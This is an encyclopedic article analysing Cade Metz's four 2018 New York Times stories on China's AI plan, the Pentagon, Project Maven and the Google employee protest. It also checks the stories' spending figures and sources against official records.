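# Cade Metz's 2018 reporting on China, the Pentagon and the AI race

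## Cade Metz, his 2018 stories and the order of events

Cade Metz is a technology reporter at The New York Times. Between February and August 2018, he wrote or co-wrote four stories for the paper about whether the United States government was responding to China's plans for artificial intelligence (AI) and whether Silicon Valley's companies and engineers would help the American military use AI. During those months, thousands of Google employees protested against their company's part in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to analyse drone video, and Google decided not to renew its contract.

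In July 2017, China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, with the aim of making China the world leader in AI by 2030. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which coordinates science policy across the federal government, would most naturally have drafted the American reply. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank on national security, comes up often because Metz quoted its fellows and because a CNAS announcement prompted one of the stories.

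Metz came from the technology press. He graduated from Duke University with an English degree in 1994, having also taken courses in mathematics and programming and interned at IBM as a programmer. *Cade Metz, Duke English Alum, Technology Correspondent* (2021), from Duke's English Department, traces his later career: about a decade at PC Magazine, then US editor of The Register, a British technology publication, then senior staff writer at Wired. The Times hired him in 2017 as its emerging technologies reporter in San Francisco. The paper's announcement, which Roush reprinted in *NY Times hires Metz to cover emerging tech*, credited him with six years at Wired covering AI, self-driving cars and virtual reality, and noted that he was already writing a book about a small group of AI researchers. The book was published in 2021 as *Genius Makers*. He told Duke that his beat meant looking at the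 people in Silicon Valley and at how their technology is changing the world. It was not a Washington or Beijing beat, and the 2018 stories were datelined San Francisco in February and March and Mountain View, where Google has its headquarters, in August. By August, though, he was also quoting a previously unreported memo from the defence secretary to the president.

### The four stories

- *As China Marches Forward on A.I., the White House Is Silent*, 12 February 2018. AI experts complain that the Trump administration has done little while China pursues a national plan.
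- *Pentagon Wants Silicon Valley's Help on A.I.*, 15 March 2018. A former deputy defence secretary sets up a task force at CNAS, and Metz asks whether technology workers will cooperate with the military.
- *How a Pentagon Contract Became an Identity Crisis for Google*, 30 May 2018, with Scott Shane and Daisuke Wakabayashi. The reporters describe the dispute inside Google over Project Maven.
- *Artificial Intelligence Is Now a Pentagon Priority. Will Silicon Valley Help?*, 26 August 2018. Defence Secretary Jim Mattis has asked President Trump for a national AI strategy, and the Pentagon is opening a Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) to coordinate its projects.

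Some copies of the story carry no date and others carry a later one, so the February date needs some support. China-US Focus quoted the opening paragraphs at length in its *Media Report* (2018) of 13 February. The Indian newspaper Business Standard republished the story as *As China marches forward on artificial intelligence, US is silent*, time-stamped 2:32 a.m. on 14 February, which was still the afternoon of the 13th in New York. Both dates are consistent with publication on Monday the 12th.

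The Times opened its technology conference, the New Work Summit, the same day. Metz put a two-paragraph version of the February argument on the conference's running page, *How Artificial Intelligence Is Edging Its Way Into Our Lives* (2018). Two of the people he had quoted spoke there on the Tuesday: Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist who had once run Google in China, and Michael Kratsios, the deputy chief technology officer then in charge of OSTP. In a later version of the page, Kratsios tells the audience that he is not worried about foreign competition, since the United States has a "30-year head start" in AI. Anyone following the paper that week could have read the complaint and then the administration's answer, though in different places.

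In the opening of the March story that CNAS reproduced from the Times, Robert Work "will announce" the task force on Thursday. In the next day's syndicated version, which WRAL TechWire ran as *The new Sputnik moment* (2018), he "announced" it. Metz evidently had the news before the launch, which is ordinary practice for a think-tank announcement but means the story's timing depended on CNAS's schedule. For the August story, *James Mattis Asks White House to Develop National AI Strategy* (Edwards, 2018), written on Tuesday 28 August, states that the Times had reported the memo on Sunday, which was the 26th.

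### Project Maven and the protest at Google

Robert Work founded Project Maven, formally the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, in April 2017, while he was deputy defence secretary. According to his founding memo, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI Experts Needed to Lead 'Project Maven' Move Within DOD*, its purpose was to "accelerate the DOD's integration of big data and machine learning". Its first task was narrower. American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch, so Maven's engineers were to train software on example images until it could find and label vehicles, people and other objects in the footage, in as many as 38 categories. Analysts could then spend their time on what the software had flagged.

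The Pentagon wanted a working system within six months, and by December 2017 it was reportedly using one against the Islamic State. The sums were small by military standards. The Center for Public Integrity, a non-profit newsroom, put the cost at about $70 million in 2017, and funding rose to $131 million in 2018, according to *Pentagon Will Expand AI Project Prompting Protests at Google*, an article on the CNAS website.

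Google's role became public on 6 March 2018, when Conger and Cameron (2018) published *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones* in Gizmodo, a technology news site. Fang (2018) credited them the same day in The Intercept, in *Google is quietly providing AI technology for drone strike targeting project*, and added that routing the contract through ECS Federal, a Virginia staffing company, had kept Google's name hidden. Google confirmed that it was supplying the Pentagon with programming interfaces for TensorFlow, its openly available machine-learning software, to help recognise objects in unclassified images. A spokesperson told Conger and Cameron that the technology "flags images for human review, and is for non-offensive uses only".

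Much of the later quarrel was about that last phrase. The Center for Public Integrity's sources confirmed that Maven's algorithms did not pick targets or order strikes. But an analyst who reviews a flagged image may be looking for someone to strike, and *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees* (Wakabayashi and Shane, 2018) notes that some drones depend on this kind of analysis to identify human targets for missiles. Google's assurances settled little, partly because Google was describing what its software did while the protesters were objecting to what the Pentagon could do with the results, and both could be accurate.

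The argument inside Google had begun shortly before the disclosure. Conger and Cameron wrote that word of the project had spread on an internal mailing list "last week", which means the end of February or the first days of March. A letter of protest then circulated among the staff. It became widely known on 4 April, when Shane and Wakabayashi (2018), in *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project*, reported that more than 3,100 employees had signed, including dozens of senior engineers. In mid-April the Tech Workers Coalition, an activist group, started a petition that also called on Amazon, Microsoft and IBM to refuse the work. C4ISRNET, in *Targeting the future of the DoD's controversial Project Maven initiative* (2018), counted only 300 signatures in late July. The two are hard to compare, but the gap is some reason for caution about headlines that attribute the reluctance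 to "Silicon Valley" as a whole. Metz reported in August that more than twenty companies had worked on Maven.

On Friday 1 June Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told employees at a weekly meeting that the company would not renew the contract. Less than a week later Google published a set of AI principles that ruled out weapons and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people. The existing deal, which the news report *Reports: Google won't renew Pentagon contract to use AI* (2018) describes as an 18-month agreement, ran out in 2019, and Google declined to continue after that. Journalists have often loosely described this as a withdrawal, as Metz did in August. Google has since returned to military work, and Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, judged that its employees had limited leverage over a new Pentagon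 contract.

### Where the stories fall in that sequence

Metz published the first of these stories on 12 February, about three weeks before the next. It came before the mailing-list row and well before anyone outside Google had reported the company's involvement in Maven. He did not mention Maven and touched on defence only in passing. The story is about research money, immigration and an understaffed White House office, and is not an early part of the Google dispute.

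Metz's story appeared on 15 March, nine days after the disclosure. He reported the disclosure in the middle of the story, attributing it to "two news outlets" and adding that some employees were angry. He could not yet report the size of the protest, since the letter with its 3,100 names stayed out of the news for another twenty days. His opening question, whether the people who work at these companies would be willing to cooperate, therefore looks better in hindsight than it could have looked to a reader that morning. He had grounds for asking it, because Conger and Cameron had already written of outraged employees. Metz also cited older grievances, among them Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about government surveillance and the FBI's attempt to make Apple help it into a locked iPhone.

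Shane, Metz and Wakabayashi's long account of Google's "identity crisis" appeared on 30 May, two days before Greene told the staff that the contract would lapse. The outcome was still open when they wrote, and they allowed that Google might "bow out", though they thought this would not slow the Pentagon much.

*Mattis Urged AI Strategy Earlier This Year, Report Says*, published by MeriTalk, notes that on 10 May the White House announced a Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence to advise it on research. According to Metz, Mattis sent his memo to Trump nearly three weeks later, which puts it at the very end of May, though the public learned of it only in August. The defence secretary was pressing for a national effort just as the Pentagon was about to lose its best-known AI contractor. In late June the Pentagon announced the JAIC. On 28 June an internal memo, later published by the Center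 for Public Integrity, went to some fifty defence officials with the admission that "we have stumbled unprepared into a contest over the strategic narrative". By the time Metz returned to the subject on 26 August, the department had already lost one public argument and was trying to avoid losing another.

### What the Times had already covered

Most of the basic situation was already familiar to the paper's readers. On 11 May 2016 John Markoff, then one of its technology reporters, published *Pentagon Turns to Silicon Valley for Edge in Artificial Intelligence*. He reported from Mountain View on Defence Secretary Ashton Carter's fourth trip to Silicon Valley in little more than a year. Before Carter, no defence secretary had visited in two decades. Markoff wrote that the Pentagon wanted AI because it was worried about China and Russia, and that younger Silicon Valley executives, especially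 AI researchers, had shown little interest in having the military use their work.

Markoff and Metz also used some of the same examples. Markoff recalled that David Packard, co-founder of Hewlett-Packard, had served as Nixon's deputy defence secretary, and Metz did the same in March 2018. Markoff cited the robot-car races sponsored by Darpa, the Pentagon's research agency, and so did Metz in August. Both sought comment from CNAS. Such overlap is common in beat reporting and is not a criticism of Metz. The new elements in 2018 were a published Chinese plan, a new administration in Washington, and a reluctance now expressed through organised protest by employees rather than executives' preferences.

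In October 2016 the New York Times reported that the Pentagon had put AI at the centre of its strategy "almost unnoticed outside defense circles". Roll Call quoted the passage in *Pentagon Puts AI at Center of Defense Strategy*. On 3 February 2017 Markoff and Matthew Rosenberg wrote about China's accelerating AI research. A commentator at Strategic Study India (2017), discussing their article, called AI a race perhaps as critical as the one against Nazi Germany to build the atomic bomb. In May 2017, two months before the State Council issued its plan, a Times headline asked whether China was outsmarting America in AI. The article, which Slashdot excerpted in *Is China Outsmarting America in AI?*, described a coming multibillion-dollar Chinese programme, based on accounts from two professors who had advised on it.

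Robert Work links the older coverage to the newer. He was deputy defence secretary from 2014 to 2017. Markoff drew on his public statements in 2016, when Work was promoting "Centaur Warfighting", his term for pairing human abilities with AI in systems that respond faster than humans alone could. Work started Maven in his last months in office and then retired. He returned to the news in March 2018 as co-chair, with the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Andrew Moore, of the task force that CNAS (2018) had set up to study AI and national security.

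Metz wrote that Work had been the driving force behind Maven. The text that WRAL TechWire ran omits that Work had also been chief executive of CNAS, which *Washington Finally Takes AI Seriously*, published by PYMNTS, mentions. Metz wrote that Work was "teaming up with" the think tank, which suggests that their relationship was newer than it was. In August Metz interviewed Work again, this time as Maven's founder, and Work complained that the Google protest had given people a skewed picture of a project that did not yet involve lethal weapons.

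## What the stories said and whom they quoted

A reporter frames a story by presenting a problem, its cause and its remedy, and he can do this through his choice of facts, comparisons and people to quote, without stating an opinion. Between February and August 2018, the problem Metz presented shifted from the White House's neglect of research to the Pentagon's uncertainty about getting the engineers it wanted.

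### February: China's plan and Washington's silence

Metz opened with China's plan, 28 pages long in English, to lead the world in AI and build an industry worth $150 billion by 2030. In The New York Times, he called it "remarkably similar" to reports the Obama administration had released at the end of 2016. By his account, both governments wanted more money for long-term research and hoped to gain researchers by educating students and recruiting abroad. Both also urged companies to share technology and data. Elsa Kania of CNAS told him the American documents were "seemingly the impetus" for the Chinese strategy.

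The rest of the argument depends on that resemblance. If China had borrowed an American plan, then Washington had let its own plan drop, and the obvious remedy was to revive it. Metz cited vacancies and proposed budget cuts as evidence of neglect. OSTP, which had overseen the 2016 reports, had no director, and the administration had left four other assistant posts empty. The American Association for the Advancement of Science had reported that Trump's 2018 budget aimed to cut research funding across the government by 15 percent.

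Metz compared the plan to the Apollo 11 moon landing, an all-in national effort, but other specialists had explained it differently. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) credits four translators, including Kania. The same four wrote an accompanying analysis, *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues). Its first part, written by Rogier Creemers and headed "Not a Moonshot, but a Legacy of Central Planning", placed the plan within the ordinary logic of Chinese development planning. The two accounts are partly compatible, because Chinese officials could have taken ideas from Washington and applied them through their own planning system. But the February story did not mention that one of Kania's co-translators had rejected the moonshot comparison.

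The last step of the argument was that research was leaving the United States. Geoffrey Hinton, a leading figure in AI at Google, had moved back to Toronto to run a new laboratory, and had taken on an Iranian researcher whom the American government had denied a visa. Google also had laboratories in Montreal, London, Paris and Beijing, Facebook was spending more in Paris, and Amazon was opening a laboratory in Germany.

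This is the weakest part of the story as an argument about China. Most of those cities are in allied countries, the employers were American, and Google had acquired DeepMind, the London laboratory, rather than moved it there. Metz conceded that the researchers were still making technology for American companies, but he argued that people eventually leave such laboratories and start businesses nearby. His example from China was Malong, an image-recognition start-up that grew out of Google's and Microsoft's work there. This is a reasonable point about local economies, but it applies to Toronto as much as to Beijing.

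Metz was careful about spending figures, writing that China's total was unclear and that American spending was also hard to establish. One Chinese "state" had promised $5 billion, and the Beijing government had promised $2 billion for an AI park. South Korea had set aside close to $1 billion and Canada $125 million. American federal spending was about $1 billion in 2015 and, by the Trump administration's count, $3 billion in 2017, though the administration warned that the two figures were not comparable. Metz included them even though, taken at face value, they show federal spending tripling, which is hard to reconcile with a headline about silence.

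He quoted six people.

| Person | Position in February 2018 | What they told Metz | Interest in the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsa Kania | Adjunct fellow at CNAS | AI has quickly become a top priority for China's leaders | Specialist in Chinese AI who had helped translate the plan |
| Tim Hwang | Director of the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative; formerly worked on AI policy at Google | The field is still waiting for direction from the White House | Leads an organisation that funds research on AI ethics |
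| Kai-Fu Lee | Head of a Chinese venture capital firm devoted to AI; formerly at Microsoft and Google | China will be one of the most powerful AI countries, perhaps the most powerful | Gains if investors believe in Chinese AI |
| Michael Kratsios | Deputy chief technology officer, running OSTP | AI has been a priority since "Day 1" | Was answering for his own office |
| Jack Clark | Head of policy at OpenAI, an AI laboratory; former journalist | The government has small initiatives but no central strategy | Works for a laboratory in the field he wants the government to support |
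| Thomas Kalil | Former head of OSTP's technology and innovation division under Obama | The administration is going in "precisely the wrong direction" | Was defending a programme his old office had drawn up |

Kratsios was the only person in the story who defended the administration, and Metz gave him room to do it. Kratsios said that many of his staff were working on AI, that he met with a coordinating committee left over from the Obama years, and that "the front line of A.I. policy is at the agencies". This is a real counter-argument, since a government can fund a good deal of research through its agencies without publishing a national strategy, but nobody else in the story responded to it. Nor did anyone ask whether plans like China's work, or whether the United States should want one.

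Metz quoted neither a Chinese official nor the text of the plan. Lee, an investor who had made his career at American companies, came closest to a voice from China. He argued that China had an enormous advantage in data because its population was large and its companies were more willing to share. Metz did not include a second opinion on this claim.

Metz's story has only one sentence on defence, about how much autonomy to give weapons. Yet Business Standard illustrated its copy with a picture of China's rocket forces and a caption about tests of a hypersonic glide vehicle. The part that non-subscribers can read there covers China's ambitions and stops just after Metz reports that Kratsios thought the concerns unfounded, before Kratsios explains why and before Clark and Kalil appear.

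### March: the Pentagon's need and the engineers' doubts

In the first sentence of the March story, Metz wrote, without attribution, that there is "little doubt" the Defense Department needs help from Silicon Valley's biggest companies. By treating the need as settled, he left open only whether the companies' employees would cooperate, which put the burden on them.

The first half of the story is about the urgency of competing with China, which had committed billions of dollars. Work believed that the United States risked falling behind. "This is a Sputnik moment," he said, referring to the shock Americans felt when the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957. His remedy was an 18-member task force that included Terah Lyons, head of the Partnership on AI, an industry group. The government had particular difficulty attracting AI specialists because technology companies were offering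 them pay packages worth millions of dollars, which no federal department could match. Andrew Moore, Work's co-chair, had warned that too many computer scientists were going to the largest internet companies. Metz also raised a concern about who would train the next generation.

Metz then wrote that relations had "soured", at least with the rank and file at some of the better-known companies, and cited the Snowden documents and the FBI's demand that Apple help it get into a gunman's iPhone. Both disputes concerned surveillance and privacy and had little to do with weapons. For objections to military AI itself, he turned to Google. In WRAL TechWire's copy of the story, he reports that top researchers at both of the company's main AI laboratories had expressed concern. DeepMind had obtained an internal ethics board as part of its sale to Google, and its co-founder Demis Hassabis had said explicitly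 that its AI would not serve military purposes.

Google was also a good example because it was on both sides. Eric Schmidt, its former executive chairman, still sat on the board of its parent company, Alphabet, while leading the Defense Innovation Board, which advised the Pentagon to work more closely with industry. Google acknowledged that military use of AI "raises valid concerns". Metz concluded it was unclear where the company would draw the line.

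The story presents the objections fairly but doesn't quote the people who held them. It quotes only two people, Work and Gregory Allen, both of whom belonged to CNAS. Allen called the companies' caution understandable and doubted that they would contribute to national security "in a substantive way". The story paraphrases Hassabis, gives Google's angry employees one sentence, and ends with Work. The deadline may explain some of this, since Google's part in Maven had been public for only nine days and employees had good reason not to talk to reporters.

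Outlets that republished the story emphasized different parts of it. The Times headline, "Pentagon Wants Silicon Valley's Help on A.I.", is about cooperation. WRAL TechWire used Work's Sputnik remark for its headline. The Houston Chronicle put the word "race" in its headline and shortened the text, dropping the whole passage on Google and the objections. CNAS posted only the opening of Metz's article, with a link to the rest, and its extract ends with the sentence about America falling behind. Readers of the Houston version or the CNAS extract would have seen the urgent part of the story but little or none of the doubt.

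Neither the February nor the March text uses the word "race", so neither uses "arms race", the narrower claim that countries are competing to build weapons. Metz came closest when he called the Obama reports an "economic call to arms". By contrast, The Next Web's *China inches toward AI supremacy as US continues to ignore science* (2017), a write-up of a CNAS report by Kania, described China as catching up in "the AI arms race". Breaking Defense's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Created Under DoD CIO* (2018) used the same phrase about Russia and China.

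Still, Apollo and Sputnik are both episodes from the space race. Anyone who knows the history will supply the missing word "race", along with the idea that one country gets there first and that governments should spend heavily to be first. Metz showed more restraint in his vocabulary than in the picture he drew. The two comparisons also gave the countries different roles. The February one likened China's effort to the American moon programme, while in March Work cast the United States as a country that had just had a Sputnik-like fright and might now respond. The moon comparison was common by then. Larry Lewis, an analyst at CNA, a research organisation with no connection to CNAS, told Breaking Defense that China was approaching AI as America had approached the moon in the sixties.

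On the day the March story appeared, Fresh Air aired a long radio interview with Metz, *Robots Are Now 'Creating New Robots,' Tech Reporter Says* (2018). He and the host, Terry Gross, discussed neural networks, driverless cars, fabricated images and the fear that a machine might resist being switched off. He did not mention the Pentagon. China came up only as a country where people play Go and where DeepMind's program had beaten the world's top player. He was sober about the technology, which he said was "just math" and had "a very long way to go" before it could imitate people. Gross chose the questions, so the omission is weak evidence of what he thought of the rivalry, but the interview doesn't support attributing the stories' urgency to Metz personally.

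### May: the argument moves inside Google

The May story focused on the objectors, who had barely been quoted in March. Shane, Metz and Wakabayashi had obtained internal emails, and the most damaging came from Fei-Fei Li, chief AI scientist at Google Cloud. A colleague had asked her how to present the Pentagon contract. Boing Boing's *Leaked memos reveal the deep divisions within Google over Pentagon contract* (2018) quotes her reply, "Avoid at ALL COSTS any mention or implication of AI." She expected the press to treat weaponised AI as "red meat". The email shows that executives had foreseen the objection and treated it first as a publicity problem.

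The reporters also set out the arguments on each side. Greene, the cloud chief, told a company meeting that the system was not for lethal purposes and that the deal was worth "only" $9 million. On 11 April Google staged a debate between Greene, the internet pioneer Vint Cerf and Meredith Whittaker, a Google researcher who led opposition to the project. They held it three times that day so that employees around the world could watch. Greene maintained that Maven did not use AI for offensive purposes. Whittaker answered that it was hard to set limits on how the Pentagon would use the technology, a difficulty Metz had raised himself in March.

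Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, offered a different defence, telling employees that it would be better for the world if militaries worked with Google as well as with traditional defence contractors. Aaron Pressman, who summarised the story for Fortune the same day, thought this reasoning could justify almost any risky decision. He also noted Google's argument that Amazon and Microsoft were already competing for such work, which is a kind of race between companies rather than countries.

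China was no longer the reason for the story and appeared in only part of a sentence. Shane and colleagues wrote that, according to military experts, "China and other developed countries" were already investing heavily in AI for defence. China was now one reason why refusing might achieve little. The sentence is in a paragraph about what the polarised debate might leave out, alongside the point that better analysis of drone video could reduce civilian casualties. The next paragraph returns to technologists who were "appalled" at the thought of helping to kill people more efficiently.

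### August: Mattis's memo and a new Pentagon office

In August Metz returned to China and connected the two earlier themes. Outside experts had complained in February that there was no national strategy, and now Mattis, the defence secretary, was privately making much the same complaint to the president. VentureBeat's *AI Weekly Trump forget Google focus on national security* (2018) summarised his memo as arguing that the United States was not keeping pace with China. Mattis also recommended a presidential commission. According to MeriTalk, he wanted the commission to inspire a "whole of country effort" that would make America a leader not only in defence but also in the "transformation of the human condition", a phrase he took from an article by Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state.

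The memo was the story's main piece of news, and the public knew it only through the Times. In an op-ed for the military news site SOFREP, Sean McWillie complained that Mattis's text was still unreleased and that people knew little beyond its existence. Trade publications such as VentureBeat and MeriTalk were repeating Metz's account, so their coverage does not independently confirm it. Metz wrote that it was unclear whether the memo had had any effect. He also included OSTP's reply that AI was already a research priority and part of the president's security strategies. Kratsios had told him much the same in February.

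The August story also introduced "military-civil fusion", China's policy of having companies, universities and the armed forces share technology. VentureBeat gave Baidu and Tencent as examples of the companies involved. The policy made a pointed contrast with Google. Metz's February reporting had attributed China's advantage to money, data and a plan, and the August story added that Chinese technologists appeared willing to work with their army. Metz did not quote any Chinese engineers on whether they were willing to do so or free to refuse.

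The Pentagon's own response was the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), which Deputy Defence Secretary Patrick Shanahan had created in late June to oversee nearly all of the military's AI work. According to Breaking Defense, the services and agencies kept control of projects under $15 million. National Law Review's *Covington Artificial Intelligence Update* explains that Shanahan wanted the centre to run large projects on urgent problems shared by several services, which he called National Mission Initiatives in his memo. Citing one unnamed person, Metz reported that the Pentagon planned to move $75 million of its annual budget into the centre, and $1.7 billion over five years.

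The idea for the JAIC predates both China's plan and the Google protest. GovAI's *JAIC* traces it to October 2016, nine months before China published its plan, when the Defense Innovation Board recommended a "centralized, focused, well-resourced organization" for applied AI research. The protest may still have changed how officials presented the centre. Ferdinando (2018), in *'Exciting, Crucial' Time in Artificial intelligence Development, Official Tells Innovation Board*, reported that Brendan McCord, who was to lead the centre, introduced it to the board in Mountain View on 12 July. In Metz's account, McCord promised attention to ethics, humanitarian concerns and AI safety, and hoped for partnerships with industry and universities.

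VentureBeat mentioned Clarifai, a computer-vision start-up that had also worked on Maven. Its chief executive, Matt Zeiler, said it had done so in the interest of national security. A view like his would have complicated the question in Metz's headline, "Will Silicon Valley Help?", by showing that some companies were willing to help the Pentagon.

### The part played by CNAS

Metz quoted people from CNAS in three of the four stories: Kania in February, Work and Allen in March, and Kania and Work again in August. He named the think tank each time, but readers could not have known how closely the February argument followed one that CNAS was already promoting. In September 2017, five months before that story, the CNAS website carried Foreign Policy's op-ed *China Is Using America's Own Plan to Dominate the Future* (2017), and the story's central claim is already in its title. In December it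 carried Defense One's *China Is On a Whole-of-Nation Push for AI* (2017), whose headline ended with "The US Must Match It". Mattis's "whole of country effort" resembles that headline, but such phrases are common in Washington, so the resemblance does not prove borrowing.

CNAS also had donors with an interest in military technology, but there is little evidence for 2018 itself. The only large grant known to have been running when the February and March stories appeared came from a charitable foundation. Hewlett Foundation's *Center for a New American Security* (2016) lists $1 million for general costs over 24 months from July 2016. Hewlett Foundation's *Center for a New American Security* (2018) lists another $250,000, given in October 2018 for a project on Congress.

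InfluenceWatch's *Center for a New American Security* lists the arms maker Northrop Grumman and the State Department among CNAS's donors of $500,000 or more in fiscal 2020. CNAS reports that in the year to September 2024, Amazon, Microsoft and Northrop Grumman each gave $500,000 or more, and Google and Eric Schmidt each gave between $250,000 and $499,999. These figures don't show who funded CNAS in 2018.

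The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group critical of CNAS, found that the think tank had recommended buying more B-21 bombers in a report that didn't disclose that their maker, Northrop Grumman, was a major donor. That is a fair reason to want funding disclosed, but a recommendation about bombers isn't evidence that a donor shaped what anyone told Metz about AI.

Work founded Maven, so he had a more direct stake than any donor. By the day of the launch he was also CNAS's senior counselor for defence, according to CNAS's *AI Task Force Press Briefing*. In the March story he described the problem and proposed the solution, and in the August story he assessed the protest against his own project. Metz told readers about Work's connection with Maven both times.

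Kania was better placed than most people in Washington to explain the Chinese plan because she had helped translate it, and she did not simply press for more military AI. In August she told Metz that the activism in Silicon Valley partly reflected deep concern about militarisation and surveillance. That month he also quoted Sophie-Charlotte Fischer, a researcher at ETH Zurich. She welcomed McCord's remarks on ethics but found the Pentagon's plans too abstract, and wanted to know whether it meant to attach weapons to AI.

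## How the stories compare with the official record

Most of the checkable figures in Metz's four stories are in the February one, about China's plan, research budgets and an inactive White House. The figures are mostly accurate, but some of the comparisons people drew from them are not.

### China's plan and the $150 billion

The State Council finished its plan on 8 July 2017 and released it on 20 July. In DigiChina's translation, the plan has three stages, each with a goal for the technology and a target for industry size. Business Standard's *China bets big on artificial intelligence* (2017) equated 400 billion yuan with $59 billion, and the dollar figures below use that rate.

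| Year | Aim for the technology | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan ($22 billion) | Over 1 trillion yuan ($150 billion) |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in theory, with some technologies leading the world | Over 400 billion yuan ($59 billion) | Over 5 trillion yuan ($740 billion) |
| 2030 | World-leading in theory, technology and applications, with China the main centre of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion yuan ($150 billion) | Over 10 trillion yuan ($1.5 trillion) |

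Metz wrote that China meant to "create an industry worth $150 billion to its economy by 2030". He correctly reported the core-industry target in the last row, which is a goal for how much business Chinese AI companies will do, not how much the government will spend. He used the smaller of the two figures for 2030; the target for related industries is ten times larger.

A month later, Amir Husain, a member of the CNAS task force, cited the same number as China's annual spending. Husain had founded SparkCognition, an AI company in Austin that did work for the Air Force. CNAS's *Transcript* (2018) records his remarks at the think tank's 15 March press briefing to launch the task force. He first said that the Chinese "are spending $150 billion, you know, in 2030", and wondered whether the United States should spend $175 billion instead of its current $1.2 billion. Later he left out the date,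 saying that American government funding was stuck at $1.2 or $1.3 billion a year "when China is spending $150 billion a year".

During the briefing, Husain presented the size China hoped its AI industry would reach by 2030 as a current annual budget more than a hundred times America's. Nobody in the transcript corrected him. A fair comparison would have required either a forecast for the American AI industry in 2030 or an estimate of the Chinese government's research spending in 2018.

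The translation also shows that military-civil fusion, a theme of Metz's August story, was public much earlier. In the plan, the State Council called for "two-way conversion" of military and civilian technology and for the two sectors to share resources. Metz did not mention this policy in February.

### What the two governments were spending

Metz's figure of about $1 billion for American federal spending in 2015 is sound. FedScoop's *White House unveils new goals for AI* gives $1.1 billion for unclassified research, citing the Obama administration's strategic plan. The $3 billion that the Trump administration claimed for 2017 is harder to explain. In a May 2018 fact sheet, the White House said that unclassified AI research had grown by "over 40%" since 2015, which would bring the total to only about $1.5 billion. It mentioned "substantial classified investments" separately, so the $3 billion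 may have included secret work or used a broader definition of AI. The increase was probably closer to 40% than to the tripling that Metz's two totals suggest, and he was right to print the administration's warning that they were not comparable.

A different problem with the two Chinese pledges he cited, of $5 billion and $2 billion, is that they may not be comparable with American federal research spending. Colvin, Liu and colleagues (2020) examined announcements of this kind in *A Brief Examination of Chinese Government Expenditures on Artificial Intelligence R&D*, written for the Science and Technology Policy Institute, a federally funded research centre in Washington. They held that a Chinese sum is comparable only if it comes from the central government, goes mainly to AI, goes mainly to research, and is likely to be paid. Their example was a $15 billion fund announced by the city of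 Tianjin, which commentators had compared with the American research budget. The money was local, was not an annual amount, did not have to go to research and had not been spent.

Both of Metz's examples fail at least the first test, and the $2 billion was for a development park, which may be mostly buildings. He did use the words "promised" and "committed". But a reader who saw $7 billion in pledges from two local governments a few lines above $1 billion a year from Washington would easily have concluded that China was far ahead.

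The best-known attempt at a national total came almost two years later, in *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending* (2019), by Acharya and Arnold of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. They started from the Chinese finance ministry's accounts for 2018, which do not list AI separately. To estimate AI's share, they searched the project descriptions published by two large funding programmes for AI-related terms, then applied the resulting percentages to the ministry's totals for basic and applied research. For military research, they had to guess how much of the unexplained spending was military and then assume that AI's share was about the same as on the civilian side.

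They concluded that the Chinese government had probably spent a few billion dollars, and they asked readers to rely only on the order of magnitude. They were more confident that it was not spending tens of billions a year. That contradicts Husain's $150 billion and a common reading of an estimate by VeraLinn Jamieson, an American general. In July 2018 she said that China's total spending on AI systems would reach at least $70 billion by 2020. Commentators often took her to mean government research, though she did not say so or explain her method.

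Acharya and Arnold judged that China was probably not "dramatically outspending" the United States. Their comparison slightly favors the United States because it sets Chinese spending in 2018 against American plans for the 2020 fiscal year. They cite a count in which the Pentagon's planned AI research budget nearly tripled between 2019 and 2020, to $4 billion, so China could have been somewhat ahead in 2018.

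Colvin and colleagues were more sceptical that anyone could produce a total. They read project descriptions instead of relying on search terms, and found that many projects that mentioned AI had little to do with it. In one programme, a keyword search found 61 projects, but they counted only 11 as mainly AI research. They identified $138 million of civilian spending in 2018 that was at least partly comparable with American figures. That figure is a minimum from a few programmes, not an alternative to the CSET estimate. The two programmes with usable data accounted for only about a tenth of the Chinese government's civilian research spending.

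Military spending is the biggest gap in both studies. According to the South China Morning Post, a later CSET analysis of more than 18,300 Chinese military contracts found that China's armed forces might be spending at least as much on AI as America's.

Even so, these estimates are hard to reconcile with Metz's description of China's plan as an "all-in effort" like the Apollo programme. At the CNAS briefing, Husain recalled that the space programme had taken between 3 and 4.5 percent of the American federal budget for about a decade. A few billion dollars for AI was a small part of the $121 billion that China's government spent on science and technology in 2018, which was only one part of its budget. China had made AI a high priority, but its government was spending a smaller share of its budget on AI than the United States had spent on space. Private money mattered too. Colvin and colleagues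 put venture capital investment in Chinese AI companies at about $6 billion that year, and the plan gave companies the leading role in choosing technologies.

### The research cut that Congress rejected

Metz reported a 15 percent cut to research. His source, the American Association for the Advancement of Science, had made a similar preliminary estimate of 16.8 percent, or $12.6 billion, which appeared in Issues in Science and Technology's *From the Hill* (2017). The cut would have been the largest in more than forty years.

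Metz's figure for the cut is reasonable for research, but not for research and development together. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development Funding* compared the request with actual spending in 2016 and found basic research down 12.1 percent and applied research down 9.6 percent. Total research and development appeared to fall by 20.6 percent, or $30.6 billion, but only because a new definition excluded $33.5 billion of development work at the Pentagon and NASA. Under the old definition, the total would have risen by 2 percent before inflation, because the administration wanted to spend much more on military development.

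But it was only a request, and by 12 February 2018 it was almost nine months old. Congress had been signalling since the previous spring that it would resist deep cuts to science, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). In early February Congress raised the spending limits, making room for another $60 billion outside defence. On 23 March Trump signed a budget that increased research spending by about 11 percent, the largest rise in fifteen years, according to *The Science Budget in 2018*, a talk the association's chief executive gave that October (Holt, 2018).

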